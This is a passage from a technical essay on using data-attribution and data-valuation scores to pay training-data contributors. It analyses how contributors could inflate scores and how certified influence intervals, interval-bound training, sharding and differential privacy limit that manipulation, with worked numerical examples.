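Suppose the supplier's score varies between seeds with a standard deviation of σ, and the company trains 100 models. Reporting the most favourable one inflates the score by about 2.5σ on average. If the contract requires an average of ten models but lets the company choose them, it can report the ten most favourable and still inflate the score by about 1.7σ. The inflated score would also look more trustworthy, because an honest average of ten models has a standard deviation of only about 0.3σ. If the ten seeds were fixed by a public draw, as described earlier, the company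 would gain nothing by training extra models.

The contract should also specify which checkpoints to use. A rule such as "the last 20 checkpoints of five runs" would remove that choice without requiring 100 training runs, and Park and colleagues' results suggest that it would lose little accuracy.

This is an argument about incentives, not a measured result. It also assumes that someone checks the training, because a company could alter the parameters of every model in an ensemble. Scoring dropout versions of the delivered model would be a poor substitute for that check, since every version inherits the altered parameters.

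Averaging is also a problem when payment depends on a particular output, because an ensemble score describes what training on the data tends to produce, while the customer uses one model trained with one seed. If a song strongly influenced that model but would have had little effect on most others, averaging will hide a real contribution. Park and colleagues defend averaging by arguing that the training data can't explain differences caused by the seed. That is reasonable for explaining a training method, but a songwriter might prefer payment based on the model that customers use.

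### Medians, trimmed means and disagreement

Instead of the mean, a payer could use the median, which is the middle score, or a trimmed mean, which drops a fixed share of the highest and lowest scores before averaging. Both limit the damage from a minority of bad models. If eight models give an example a score of 1 and a company has altered a ninth to give it 50, the mean is 6.4 but the median is still 1. The median keeps some protection as long as fewer than half the models are corrupt. But with normally distributed noise and many models, it needs about 57% more training runs than the mean for the same precision.

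Taking the median or trimmed mean of the scores instead of the mean does not help when the attacker has altered the data. If an alteration adds δ to an example's score on every model, all three rise by δ.

Disagreement between models may be more useful there. An alteration tuned to one model might produce a very high score on that model and ordinary scores on the rest, and a payer could withhold payment for examples whose scores vary this much. But an attacker with 50 stand-in models can look for alterations that raise all 50 scores by similar amounts. Honest contributors could also lose payment, because scores for a hospital's records of a rare disease, for example, may vary widely between models. Agreement between models also doesn't show that a score is right, as Nguyen and colleagues found when they compared scores with the results of retraining.

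Neither Deng and colleagues nor Wang and colleagues tested medians, trimmed means or disagreement checks against an attacker who knows the rule. The median's resistance to a corrupt minority follows from arithmetic, but how well a disagreement check would withstand such an attacker is an open question.

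## Certified intervals for influence scores

An average over 100 models is a single number, so it doesn't show a payer how far someone could have pushed the score. A certified interval would show this, because it is a range that provably contains the score after any change to the data within a stated limit. Li, Li and Chen (2025) propose such intervals for influence functions and for TRAK in *Natural Geometry of Robust Data Attribution*. To their knowledge, the TRAK intervals are the first certified bounds for neural network attribution that are narrow enough to be useful. But the intervals are only first-order approximations. They also hold the scored example fixed, so they give almost no protection against a contributor who edits its own data.

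### How far a dataset has moved

A certificate needs a measure of how much the data has changed. Li and colleagues use the Wasserstein distance, which treats a dataset as a pile of earth divided equally among its examples. The distance between two datasets is the least work needed to reshape one pile into the other, where work is the amount of earth times how far it moves. In a dataset of ten numbers, changing a 6 to a 14 moves a tenth of the earth by 8, so the distance is 0.8. Raising all ten numbers by 0.8 gives the same distance. The measure also covers adding or removing examples, since this changes the shares.

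The *robust influence interval* of a training example i runs from the lowest to the highest score that i could have for a given test example when the model trains on any dataset within distance ε of the real one:

$$\Bigl[\;\inf_{W(P',P)\le\varepsilon} I_{P'}(i),\;\;\sup_{W(P',P)\le\varepsilon} I_{P'}(i)\;\Bigr].$$

Here P is the real dataset, P′ is an altered one, W is the Wasserstein distance, and I is the influence score. Li and colleagues leave out the factor 1/n and measure the effect of giving an example more weight, so an example with a negative score lowers the test loss.

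Removing one of n examples moves the dataset by at most the diameter of the data divided by n. Li and colleagues conclude that an interval with an ε at least this large contains the leave-one-out effect, provided ε is also small enough to ignore higher-order terms. For a smooth convex loss, the exact interval contains this effect, apart from a factor of at most n/(n − 1), because the effect is an average of the scores along the path from the full dataset to the reduced one. This argument doesn't cover the interval that people can compute in practice.

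### The sensitivity kernel

Nobody can try every dataset within ε, so Li and colleagues use calculus again. They work out how fast the score of i changes when a little weight moves to some record z. The answer is the sensitivity kernel:

$$S(z)=\underbrace{u^{\top}(H_z-H)\,v}_{\text{Hessian part}}+\underbrace{w^{\top}H_{\text{test}}\,v+u^{\top}H_i\,w}_{\text{gradient part}}.$$

The vectors u, v and w are the gradients of the loss on the test example, i and z, respectively, each multiplied by the inverse Hessian. H_z, H_test and H_i are the second derivatives of the loss on z, the test example and i. The Hessian part measures how the new weight changes the average curvature. The gradient part measures how that weight shifts the trained parameters, which changes the gradients of i and the test example. According to Li and colleagues, earlier work omitted the gradient part.

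The most that someone can gain by moving the data a total distance of ε is ε times the steepest slope of S, a result known as Kantorovich duality. This gives the closed form

$$I_P(i)\;\pm\;\varepsilon L,\qquad L=\sup_{z\neq z'}\frac{|S(z)-S(z')|}{\|z-z'\|}.$$

L is called a Lipschitz constant. The theorem also has a remainder that shrinks as ε², and the algorithm drops it.

For example, suppose 20 of 100 patients recovered, and a logistic regression with no inputs gives everyone a 20% chance of recovery. A recovered patient's score for a recovered test patient is −0.8/0.2 = −4. Every patient has the same curvature, so the Hessian part is zero. The gradient part is 8 for a patient who recovered and −2 for one who did not. If the two outcomes are one unit apart, L is 8 − (−2) = 10. Changing one patient's outcome moves the dataset by 0.01, so the interval is −4 ± 10 × 0.01, or −4.1 to −3.9.

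The real score falls outside the interval in both directions, at −3.76 with 21 recoveries and −4.26 with 19. Most of the error comes from a term missing from the kernel. When the predicted recovery rate changes, so does the curvature of every patient's loss, and Li and colleagues' derivation omits this change. Including it requires the third derivative of the loss, raises L to 25, and widens the interval to between −4.25 and −3.75, which covers −3.76 but not −4.26. The rest of the error comes from the dropped remainder. The missing term affects logistic regression, the usual convex classifier, but not linear regression, because the third derivative of squared error is zero.

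The algorithm also estimates L from the training data, by taking the steepest slope between any two training records. This estimate never exceeds the true L, but it can be too low, since an attacker may submit a record from a region where the slope is steeper. For n examples and p parameters, the method needs one training run plus on the order of n²p² + p³ operations. Inverting the Hessian takes p³, and evaluating the kernel on every pair of examples takes n²p². With 50,000 examples and 5,130 parameters, n²p² is about 7 × 10¹⁶.

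Dropping higher-order terms tends to make influence look too small. Rubinstein and Hopkins, in *Rescaled Influence Functions*, report that first-order estimates often understate the effect of removing data, especially when a model has at least about as many parameters as examples. The error can be bounded instead of ignored. *Reduced Cost Influence Functions for Predict-then-Optimize under Noisy Data* (2026), which scores training data for models whose predictions feed into an optimisation problem, proves that an influence score differs from its leave-one-out version by at most

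$$\frac{C\,\|r\|}{n},$$

where r is the model's error on the example. The proof uses the same leverage correction that made the estimate exact for the average of ten numbers. The bound covers only the removal of one example, and C grows as the smallest eigenvalue of the feature covariance shrinks. In deep networks that eigenvalue is tiny.

### Flat directions in deep features

Li and colleagues don't apply their convex formula to neural networks, because a small change in the data can send training to a different solution altogether. They turn to TRAK, which keeps the trained network fixed. In their version, the score is

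$$\phi_{\text{test}}^{\top}\,Q^{-1}\phi_i,\qquad Q=\frac1n\sum_j\phi_j\phi_j^{\top}+\lambda I,$$

where φ is an example's gradient and Q, the feature covariance, records how much the gradients vary in each direction. The small constant λ keeps Q invertible.

Multiplying by the inverse of Q magnifies directions in which the gradients hardly vary, an effect Li and colleagues call *spectral amplification*. For ResNet-18 features on CIFAR-10, the condition number of Q (its largest eigenvalue divided by its smallest) was 2.71 × 10⁵, and the inverse magnified a small step in the flattest direction 10,000 times. With Euclidean distance, this amplification produced a Lipschitz constant of 7.71 × 10⁷ and intervals so wide that they all overlapped.

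The amplification of 10,000 is partly due to the choice of λ. Li and colleagues used λ = 0.0001, and 1/λ is 10,000, so the smallest eigenvalue was essentially λ, the constant they had added. A λ of 0.01 would limit the amplification to 100, but it would also change the scores.

Their remedy is to measure distance differently. The *natural distance* between two examples is

$$d(z,z')=\sqrt{(\phi(z)-\phi(z'))^{\top}\,Q^{-1}\,(\phi(z)-\phi(z'))}.$$

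This rescales every direction by how much the training gradients vary in it, so a step in a flat direction counts as a long one. An example's length in the new units is the square root of its self-influence, SI = φᵀQ⁻¹φ. (This is n times the leverage used earlier.) For a fixed network the kernel reduces to a product of two terms, one for the test example and one for i, and the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality then gives

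$$L_{\text{nat}}\;\le\;2\,\sqrt{SI_{\text{test}}}\,\sqrt{SI_i}\;R,$$

where R is the length of the longest training example. The interval for example i is its TRAK score plus or minus ε times this bound.

The calculation needs one training run, a gradient for each example, and on the order of nd² + d³ operations for n examples and d parameters. At the size of Li and colleagues' experiment, that is tens of thousands of times fewer operations than the convex algorithm would need. The calculation would still be too large for a whole ResNet-18, because a covariance matrix for its roughly 11 million parameters would have more than 100 trillion entries. Applying it to the whole network would require compressing the gradients first, as TRAK normally does.

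Fu, Wang and Chandrasekaran (2026), in *Challenges in Enabling Private Data Valuation*, found the same amplification while studying privacy. Differential privacy adds random noise to hide each record, and the amount of noise depends on the most that any one record could change the output. They found that adding λ, compressing gradients and averaging all smooth influence scores in practice, but none limits this maximum change for every dataset. Of the 12 valuation methods they compare, including TRAK and Data Banzhaf, only a nearest-neighbour method that ignores distant examples has such a limit. Natural distance doesn't provide one either, because Q and R both come from the dataset.

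### From 0% to 68.7%

Li and colleagues took a ResNet-18 already trained on ImageNet and trained only its last layer, which has 5,130 parameters, on the 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images. They count the ranking of two training images as certified if the intervals for the images' influence scores on a given test image do not overlap.

| Distance | Lipschitz constant | Certified pairs |
|---|---|---|
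| Euclidean | 7.71 × 10⁷ | 0% |
| Natural | 1.01 × 10⁶ | 68.7% |

A certified percentage means little without its ε. Li and colleagues plot the percentage against ε but do not state in the text which ε gives 68.7%. Their formulas imply an upper limit on ε. For a test image of length t and two training images of lengths a and b, all in natural units, the two scores can differ by at most t(a + b), while the half-widths of their intervals add up to 2εR × t(a + b). The intervals can therefore be separate only if 2εR is less than 1. Because the algorithm limits t to √2 × R, a constant of 1.01 × 10⁶ is possible only if R is at least 71. So ε must be below about 0.007 for any pair to be certified, except for test images long enough to reach that limit on t.

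With 50,000 images, an ε of 0.007 allows 350 units of movement in total. Images on opposite sides of the data can be 142 units apart, so this is enough to move two images all the way across and a third partway, whereas Wang and colleagues' attacker altered 100 images. Even the 0.007 limit is optimistic, because it assumes that one training gradient points exactly along the test gradient and the other exactly against it. If the cosines are 0.1 and −0.1 instead, the limit on ε is 0.0007, which isn't enough to move even one image from the edge of the data to the centre.

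The 76-fold drop in the constant is mostly a change of units. One Euclidean unit in the flattest direction equals 100 natural units, because 1/√0.0001 = 100. Converted back to Euclidean units, the natural constant is 1.01 × 10⁸, slightly worse than the 7.71 × 10⁷ it replaces. The 0% and 68.7% figures also don't measure protection against the same adversary. At the same ε, natural distance allows far less movement in flat directions than Euclidean distance does, and about five times more in the steepest one. An attacker has no reason to stay within these limits and would choose the flat directions, where small steps have the largest effect. Neither distance describes what a contributor controls, which is the pixels, and the theory doesn't limit how far a small change in pixels can move a gradient.

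Li and colleagues also prove that the ratio between the two constants grows with the square root of the condition number. The predicted ratio here is roughly 500, about seven times what they measured. In a second run with 5,000 images, the predicted ratio was 430 and the measured ratio was 3,015, about seven times the prediction. The theorem allows for an unknown constant factor, but a payer could hardly use it for prediction.

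The percentages are also weaker evidence about deep networks than they appear. The experiment trained only the last layer, which amounts to logistic regression on fixed features, a convex problem. Training therefore could not jump to a different solution, which is the danger that led Li and colleagues to abandon their convex method.

### A stable ranking can still be wrong

Natural W-TRAK, a method by Li and colleagues, adds intervals around TRAK's scores but leaves the scores unchanged. A payer who uses the scores will therefore pay each contributor, honest or not, the same amount as under TRAK, and a certified ranking is no better than TRAK's own.

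Tong, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding What TRAK Gets Right and Wrong*, worked out the error that each step of TRAK introduces, mainly for models with fewer parameters than examples. Replacing the network with a linear approximation can cause an error as large as the influence being estimated. The shortcut for leave-one-out retraining causes a much smaller error, by a factor of about √n. Compressing the gradients from d numbers to k multiplies the score of a closely related training example by about k/d, and that of an unrelated example by about √(k/d). With hundredfold compression, the related example's score falls a hundredfold and the unrelated one's tenfold, so the ratio between them falls tenfold.

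Tong and colleagues conclude that TRAK can still separate examples with a large influence from those with a small influence, but that its exact ranking can differ a lot from the ranking obtained by retraining. A payment rule with a cut-off at 100th place depends on the exact ranking. Li and colleagues' experiment avoids most of the error from linear approximation and compression, because the outputs of a last layer are already linear in its weights and 5,130 parameters need no compression. Both kinds of error would affect a certificate for a whole network.

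Li and colleagues' removal tests gave mixed results. On MNIST, removing the highest-scoring examples raised the test loss 2.1 times as fast as removing random ones. On CIFAR-10, removing the highest-scoring examples did not consistently lower accuracy. Li and colleagues suggest that many of these examples were outliers, hard cases or labelling errors.

### Changes that break the interval

A reader can check the TRAK interval by hand in a one-feature example. Suppose there are 10,000 records, each with a gradient of 1 or −1, and λ is negligible. Then Q and R are both 1, and natural distance equals ordinary distance. For a test record with a gradient of 1, each record's score equals its own gradient and the Lipschitz constant is 2. The first row below is for a record whose score starts at −1, and the other two are for a record whose score starts at 1.

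| Change | Distance moved (ε) | Interval | Score after the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| A contributor changes its own record from −1 to 1 | 0.0002 | −1.0004 to −0.9996 | 1 |
| All other records shrink from ±1 to ±0.9 | 0.1 | 0.8 to 1.2 | 1.23 |
| One other record changes from 1 to 1,001 | 0.1 | 0.8 to 1.2 | 0.01 |

The problem in the first row is the most serious for payments. The interval describes how the score of a fixed example moves when the rest of the dataset changes. A contributor who edits its own example replaces the thing being scored, so the interval for the original example does not apply to the new one. Wang and colleagues used this attack to multiply their payments. The interval is relevant when an attacker alters its own data to shift somebody else's score.

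The dropped remainder causes the failure in the second row. The repair is easy: dividing the half-width by 1 − 2εR turns the approximation into a true bound, as long as 2εR is below 1 and no altered example is longer than R. The second row's interval becomes 0.75 to 1.25, which contains 1.23. The repair halves the largest ε at which any pair of CIFAR-10 images could be certified, to about 0.0035, but it widens the intervals by only 11% when 2εR is 0.1. Certifying most pairs already requires a small 2εR, so most of the 68.7% would probably still be certified.

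In the third row, the altered record is far longer than any record in the original data. R comes from the training examples, but the interval's definition allows examples to move anywhere. To prevent this problem, a payer can reject or shrink any new example longer than R before computing scores.

Even a repaired interval would assume that the network stays fixed. Retraining on altered data would change the gradients themselves, and the TRAK kernel has no term for that change. The omission is odd because it corresponds to the gradient part that Li and colleagues criticise earlier work for leaving out. *Exact Certification of Data-Poisoning Attacks Using Mixed-Integer Programming* (Sosnin, Knapp and colleagues, 2026) includes training by expressing the attack, every training step and the final test as one optimisation problem. Its certificates are exact but cover only small models, and they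 bound a poisoned model's behaviour, not its attribution scores.

Li and colleagues deliberately add another weakness by capping a test example's self-influence at twice the largest self-influence in the training set. They do this because a test example unlike the training data can have an enormous self-influence. When the cap applies, it makes the intervals too narrow, although they describe it as conservative. If a test example's true self-influence is eight times the training maximum, the cap halves the width of every interval for that example but leaves the scores unchanged. Rankings for the test examples least like the training data then look more certain than the theorem allows. A songwriter disputing the score for an unusual generated track would be relying on these intervals.

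Since Li and colleagues published the method in December 2025, nobody appears to have replied to them or tested their intervals against a deliberate attack.

### Self-influence as a warning

An interval's width may be more useful than its endpoints. The width grows with the square root of self-influence, so an example altered to have a large gradient gets a wide interval. A payer could inspect examples with wide intervals before paying for them.

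The payer would have to check the interval's width, since an altered example can still pass certification. Suppose an attacker's example has a score of 1 and an interval of 0.5 to 1.5, while an honest example has a score of 2 and an interval of 1.5 to 2.5. If the attacker makes their example's gradient six times as large without exceeding R, both the score and the width grow sixfold. The new interval is 3 to 9, so the attacker's example is now certified to rank above the honest one. Paying by the lower end of the interval would not help, because that rises from 0.5 to 3.

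A malicious contributor could also widen other people's certified intervals, because every interval depends on R, the length of the longest training example. R can be as high as √n, which is about 224 for 50,000 images. If R starts at 71, one extreme record could make every interval about three times as wide.

There is some evidence that deliberate alterations raise self-influence. Do, Chandrasekaran and Alabi (2025), in *Efficiently Attacking Memorization Scores*, studied sellers who want high *memorization scores*. An example's memorization score is the probability that a model trained on it labels it correctly, minus the same probability for a model trained without it. This is self-influence measured by retraining. Their most effective attack replaces an image, treated as a matrix, with its pseudoinverse (a generalised matrix inverse), rescales the result to valid pixel values and keeps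 the label. The seller needs no knowledge of the model or others' data.

With 100 altered images and a ResNet-18, the average memorization score rose from 0.10 to 0.30 on CIFAR-10 and from 0.01 to 0.37 on MNIST, while test accuracy did not fall significantly. Do and colleagues trained only 100 models per measurement, though the original method calls for thousands. They rightly treat the result as a danger for markets that pay for memorized examples. The result is good for a payer who uses self-influence only to flag suspicious data, because the attack raises the scores that trigger a flag.

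Subtler edits may not raise self-influence. When Do and colleagues nudged images just far enough to cross the classifier's decision boundary, three proxies for memorization that take less compute barely changed. Nobody appears to have measured the self-influence of Wang and colleagues' altered images, which look almost normal and still earn more. An attacker who knows about the alarm can also raise its score by aligning its example's gradient more closely with the target's. A TRAK score is the product of the two gradients' lengths and the cosine of the angle between them, so raising only the cosine from 0.05 to 0.15 triples the score and leaves self-influence unchanged. Gradients with thousands of dimensions are usually close to perpendicular, which leaves plenty of room to increase the cosine.

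Li and colleagues tested whether self-influence can detect random labelling errors by giving wrong labels to 5,000 of the 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images. The mislabelled images had, on average, 5.12 times the self-influence of the others. A randomly chosen mislabelled image had higher self-influence than a randomly chosen correctly labelled one 97% of the time (AUROC 0.970). The 20% of images with the highest self-influence included 94.1% of the mislabelled ones.

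Part of this success probably has little to do with geometry. Li and colleagues compute φ from the gradient of the loss, which is large whenever the model's prediction doesn't match the label. Ranking the images by their loss might therefore work nearly as well, but they don't report that comparison.

Random errors are probably much easier to find than alterations like Wang and colleagues', which keep the correct labels. Genuine but unusual data would also be flagged. In Li and colleagues' test, the top fifth held 4,705 mislabelled images and 5,295 correct ones, which is acceptable for a curator who only wants a list to check by hand. Fraud would be rarer than the errors in that test. If 100 of 11,000 images were altered, and were as easy to detect as random errors, the same threshold would catch 94 of them and flag about 1,280 genuine ones.

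## Bounds obtained from training procedures that limit each example's effect

The Wasserstein intervals hold the trained network fixed and do not cover a contributor who edits the example being scored. Guarantees based on the training procedure can cover changes to both the network and the scored example. A proven limit on how far any permitted change to the data could move the trained model implies limits on the scores. One method analyses ordinary training, while partitioning and differential privacy alter training so that no single example can have much effect.

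### From utility to scores

Suppose that, for every permitted change to the data, the utility lies between a and b when example i is in the training set, and between c and d when it is not. The leave-one-out value is the first utility minus the second, so it must lie in

$$[\,a-d,\;\;b-c\,].$$

Bounding an example's value by subtracting utility bounds is an inference from published bounds on trained models, not a result from the papers that prove those bounds. If the utility is between 0.86 and 0.92 with the example and between 0.85 and 0.91 without it, the value lies between −0.05 and 0.07. This interval is correct but too wide to be much use for an example whose honest value is 0.01. It is wider than necessary because both utilities depend on the same altered dataset. Sabotage that lowers one will usually lower the other, but the subtraction pairs the worst case of one with the best case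 of the other.

The interval is narrower when only the owner of example i cheats, and only by altering i. Removing i also removes the alteration, so c and d are equal, and one training run is enough to measure them. If both are 0.88, the value lies between −0.02 and 0.04.

A semivalue is a weighted average of such differences, so we can bound it by taking the same weighted average of their intervals. But this requires a bound for every subset, in addition to the already large number of training runs.

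### Carrying intervals through training

Sosnin, Müller and colleagues (2024), in *Certified Robustness to Data Poisoning in Gradient-Based Training*, introduced a way to compute these limits for neural networks. Sosnin, Wicker and colleagues (2025), in *Abstract Gradient Training*, extended it to more kinds of change. The method keeps a lower and an upper limit for every parameter:

1. Start from the initial parameters, where both limits are equal.
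2. For each example in the next batch, compute limits on its gradient that hold for every model within the current parameter limits.
3. Find the lowest and highest average gradient that any permitted change to the batch could produce.
4. Take a training step with each extreme, which gives new and usually wider limits. Repeat until training ends.

The final limits contain every model that training on a permitted dataset could have produced. The lowest utility of any model within them is therefore a guaranteed minimum under any permitted attack.

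Step 3 depends on how the attacker can change the data. If the attacker can remove up to n examples, the highest average for each parameter comes from dropping the n smallest gradients. If the attacker can make small edits to n examples, the method adds the n largest effects those edits could have. If the attacker can replace n examples with anything, a new gradient could be arbitrarily large, so the developer has to clip every gradient coordinate to [−κ, κ] during training. The n new examples then add at most nκ to the sum.

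Leave-one-out values measure the effect of removing one example. Sosnin and colleagues compared four kinds of change on a two-dimensional dataset, and removal gave the tightest bounds. One bounded training run covers the removal of any single example, so it bounds every example's leave-one-out value. But it gives every example the same range, so it can't rank them.

The guarantee assumes that the data order, initial parameters and training settings stay fixed, so it applies to a single random seed. A payer who wants values averaged over seeds has to compute a bound for each run and average the bounds.

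### Why the limits widen

A model that is just the mean of 100 numbers shows the main weakness. Suppose gradient descent finds the mean, starting from zero with a learning rate of 0.1 and using all the numbers at every step. An attacker who can change one number by up to 1 can change the mean by at most 0.01.

| Training steps | True range of the trained parameter | Range from interval arithmetic |
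|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.013 | 0.032 |
| 50 | 0.020 | 2.3 |
| 100 | 0.020 | 276 |

Two runs that start apart move closer together because both move toward the mean, and each step multiplies the gap between them by 0.9. But interval arithmetic combines the highest parameter with the lowest gradient, although the lowest gradient belongs to the lowest parameter. It therefore multiplies the gap by 1.1 at every step, and the error compounds.

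Neural networks showed the same pattern. In tests on household electricity data, Sosnin and colleagues found that wider networks, deeper networks and higher learning rates all loosened the bounds. Larger batches tightened them, because the same number of altered examples had less effect on the batch average. Useful guarantees often required larger batches or fewer passes through the data than developers normally use. The bounds were also looser for multi-class problems than for regression or binary classification.

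Exact optimisation can replace interval arithmetic when the model is tiny. Sosnin and colleagues trained a ten-parameter classifier on 128 examples and allowed the attacker to flip one label. Interval arithmetic took two seconds and gave parameter limits with a total width of 340, while exact optimisation took 54 minutes and reduced the total width to 15. They checked the result by retraining with each possible flip. When so few changes are possible, a payer could do the same instead of computing bounds. Bounds are more useful when there are too many possible changes to try, as with arbitrary edits to an image.

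The larger tests still used small networks, and two of them bounded only the fine-tuning of the last layers:

| Task | Part of the model trained | Seconds per step, ordinary | Seconds per step, with bounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Household electricity use | whole fully connected network | 0.12 | 0.25 |
| MNIST digits, reduced to 32 features | whole classifier | 1.1 | 1.6 |
| Retinal scans | final dense layer | 0.10 | 0.96 |
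| Steering angles from road images | dense layers | 42 | 53 |

Sosnin and colleagues describe the overhead as typically less than double. That is about right for three of the tasks, but a bounded run on the retinal scans took nearly ten times as long as an ordinary one.

The retinal test also comes closest to a valuation. The researchers first trained a model without one rare disease, then fine-tuned it on batches of 6,000 scans, 3,000 of which showed that disease. About 600 of those 3,000 could have had wrong labels before the guaranteed accuracy fell to that of the original model. Up to that point, the fine-tuning round has a guaranteed value of at least zero, because the original model's accuracy doesn't depend on the new scans. For image edits that could change each pixel by 0.02, the guarantee held up to about 500 altered scans.

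### Training on separate shards

*Deep Partition Aggregation* (Levine and Feizi, 2020) divides the data into k separate shards, trains one model on each, and classifies new cases by a vote. A fixed formula assigns each example to a shard based only on the example's content, so adding or removing other data doesn't change its shard. The method also sorts the data within each shard and fixes the random seeds. Removing an example therefore changes one model and leaves the other k − 1 unchanged.

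If the utility is the average accuracy of the k models, removing one example can change it by at most 1/k. Altering one can change it by up to 2/k, because the altered example may be assigned to a different shard and so affect two models. These limits do not apply to the accuracy of the majority vote. If the correct answer leads by a single vote on every test case, changing one model could reduce the vote's accuracy from 100% to zero.

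More shards mean a lower cap but less data for each model. Levine and Feizi's results on CIFAR-10 show how much accuracy this costs:

| Shards | Cap on the effect of one removal | Average accuracy of the models | Accuracy of the vote | Time to train all the models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.02 | 56.4% | 70.2% | 75 minutes |
| 250 | 0.004 | 35.2% | 55.7% | 145 minutes |
| 1,000 | 0.001 | 23.2% | 44.5% | 300 minutes |

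If only the labels might be false, every model can learn from all the images but use only its own shard's labels. With 1,000 shards, the vote is then 89.0% accurate. But this version would not have stopped the attackers who multiplied their payments in earlier experiments, because they edited the images and left the labels correct.

Sharding makes leave-one-out values faster to compute, because valuing an example means retraining only one small model. It also gives stronger guarantees than interval arithmetic. In a test on MNIST with flipped labels, Sosnin and colleagues found that sharding did better than their own interval method at every attack size. Their method took seconds, however, while they estimated about 20 hours for sharding's 3,000 models. Levine and Feizi's timings imply about eight hours, plus the time to learn features from the unlabelled images.

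Variants of the method use each example to train several models. *Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (Wang, Levine and Feizi, 2022) assigns examples to models by a fixed rule and gets better guarantees for predictions made by vote. Bagging draws the subsets at random, and its guarantees hold only with a stated probability, as *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023) notes. When the models' outputs are averaged, the cap on an example's effect is the share of models trained on it. That cap is about one half for an ensemble trained on random halves of the data, like TRAK's.

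Sharding can also reward near-copies. Suppose a record adds 0.6 to any model that lacks it, and there are ten shards. One copy reaches one model and is worth 0.06. Exact duplicates go to the same shard and add nothing. But if the owner slightly alters nine copies so that all ten versions land in different shards, together they are worth 0.6, a manipulation gain of 10. For images, Levine and Feizi assign shards by the sum of the pixel values, so changing one pixel is enough to move a copy.

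A payer could instead assign shards by contributor, so that all of a contributor's data goes to one model. The contributor's total effect could then not exceed 1/k, however many examples they altered. This works only if each contributor has one account, since someone with m accounts could influence m models.

### Differential privacy as a limit on value

Differential privacy requires training to be random enough that changing one example barely changes the probability of any result. For a training procedure M, any two datasets D and D′ that differ in one example, and any set of outcomes O,

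$$\Pr[M(D)\in O]\;\le\;e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[M(D')\in O]+\delta.$$

Smaller values of ε and δ give stronger privacy. Developers usually achieve this by clipping each example's gradient and adding random noise.

The definition also limits expected utility. If the utility lies between 0 and 1, its expected value is the average, over all thresholds t from 0 to 1, of the probability that it exceeds t. Each of those probabilities obeys the inequality, so the expected utility does too. The expected utility on D′ is at most 1, so the two expected utilities can differ by at most

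$$e^{\varepsilon}-1+\delta.$$

Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2024) state this limit for marginal contributions in *Data value estimation on private gradients*, and the limit also applies to every semivalue. When ε = 0.1 and δ = 0, it is 0.105.

At larger ε the formula gives no protection. Zhou and colleagues run most of their experiments at ε = 1, where it allows a change of 1.72 in a quantity that can't exceed 1. A tighter limit comes from applying the definition to 1 − U as well as to U. With δ = 0, the two inequalities together give

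$$\frac{e^{\varepsilon}-1}{e^{\varepsilon}+1},$$

which is 0.05 at ε = 0.1 and 0.46 at ε = 1. Both formulas apply to whichever change the privacy guarantee covers. A guarantee for adding or removing one example at ε gives a guarantee for replacing one at 2ε.

An attacker who replaces m examples can multiply the probabilities by up to e^ε with each replacement, so the limit for m examples uses mε in place of ε. The table compares this limit with the sharding limit of 2m/k.

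| Examples replaced | 1,000 shards | Privacy at ε = 0.1, simple formula | Privacy at ε = 0.1, tighter formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.002 | 0.105 | 0.050 |
| 5 | 0.01 | 0.65 | 0.24 |
| 10 | 0.02 | no limit | 0.46 |
| 100 | 0.2 | no limit | 0.9999 |

The cap on the value of any one example still holds when an attacker controls many others, because the definition of differential privacy covers every pair of neighbouring datasets. But the cap on the total value of the attacker's examples grows with their number. The privacy limits also hold only on average over the training noise, whereas the sharding limit holds in every run.

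### Private valuation in practice

Zhou and colleagues apply differential privacy directly to valuation, although they aim to protect contributors' data and not to stop manipulation. Their main finding is that the obvious approach, adding noise while estimating a semivalue from k random orders, fails. It uses each contributor's gradients k times, and each use leaks some information, so keeping the overall privacy guarantee fixed requires noise whose variance grows in proportion to k. For linear regression and regularised logistic regression, they prove that the variance of the estimated value also grows at least in proportion to k, so sampling more orders makes the scores worse. In their experiments, the scores did about as well as random selection.

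Their remedy mixes each new noisy gradient with the average of the contributor's earlier ones, which cancels much of the noise. In one version, the uncertainty stops growing with k. The resulting scores found mislabelled data better than scores computed with independent noise. A payer who wants to cap values but doesn't need privacy can avoid the problem, because the cap requires a fixed ε for each training run, not for all the runs together.

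*Differentially Private Shapley Values for Data Evaluation* (Watson, Andreeva and colleagues, 2022) protects the published values instead of the trained models. It reports that the private values were still useful compared with a baseline. Whether this kind of privacy limits manipulation depends on who sees the scores. Fu and colleagues distinguish between publishing every score and telling each owner only its own. In the second setting, the guarantee protects everyone else's records but doesn't limit how much an owner's score can depend on its own record, so it doesn't stop an owner from editing a record to raise its score.

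### What the cap costs honest contributors

These training procedures reduce the model's dependence on every example, so a hospital's genuine records of a rare disease lose measured value along with altered images. Zhou and colleagues accept that stronger privacy lowers the value of honest contributors' data, because the noise destroys some of the information in it. That is reasonable for a contributor who asked for privacy, but less so for one whose data loses influence because the payer is guarding against other people's fraud. Sharding and differential privacy also make the model learn less from the hospital's records, which capping payments alone would not do.

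The caps are also loose compared with an average example's value. If an untrained model has a utility of zero, the Shapley values of n examples add up to at most 1, so their average is at most 1/n. With k shards, the cap of 1/k is therefore at least n/k times the average, where n/k is the number of examples per shard. On CIFAR-10 with 1,000 shards, which already lowers accuracy to 44.5%, an attacker could raise an average example's value fiftyfold without exceeding the cap. Differential privacy at ε = 0.1 allows a 2,500-fold increase. Reducing that to tenfold would take an ε of about 0.0004, which requires far more noise.

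A cap also does not protect rankings. Under a top-k payment rule, an attacker only has to outscore its competitors, and the cap lowers their scores too.

With a few large contributors, the cap can be close to the average value. If each of twelve companies has its own shard, no company's value can exceed 1/12, which is also the highest possible average. But each model would then be trained on only one of the twelve datasets the payer bought.
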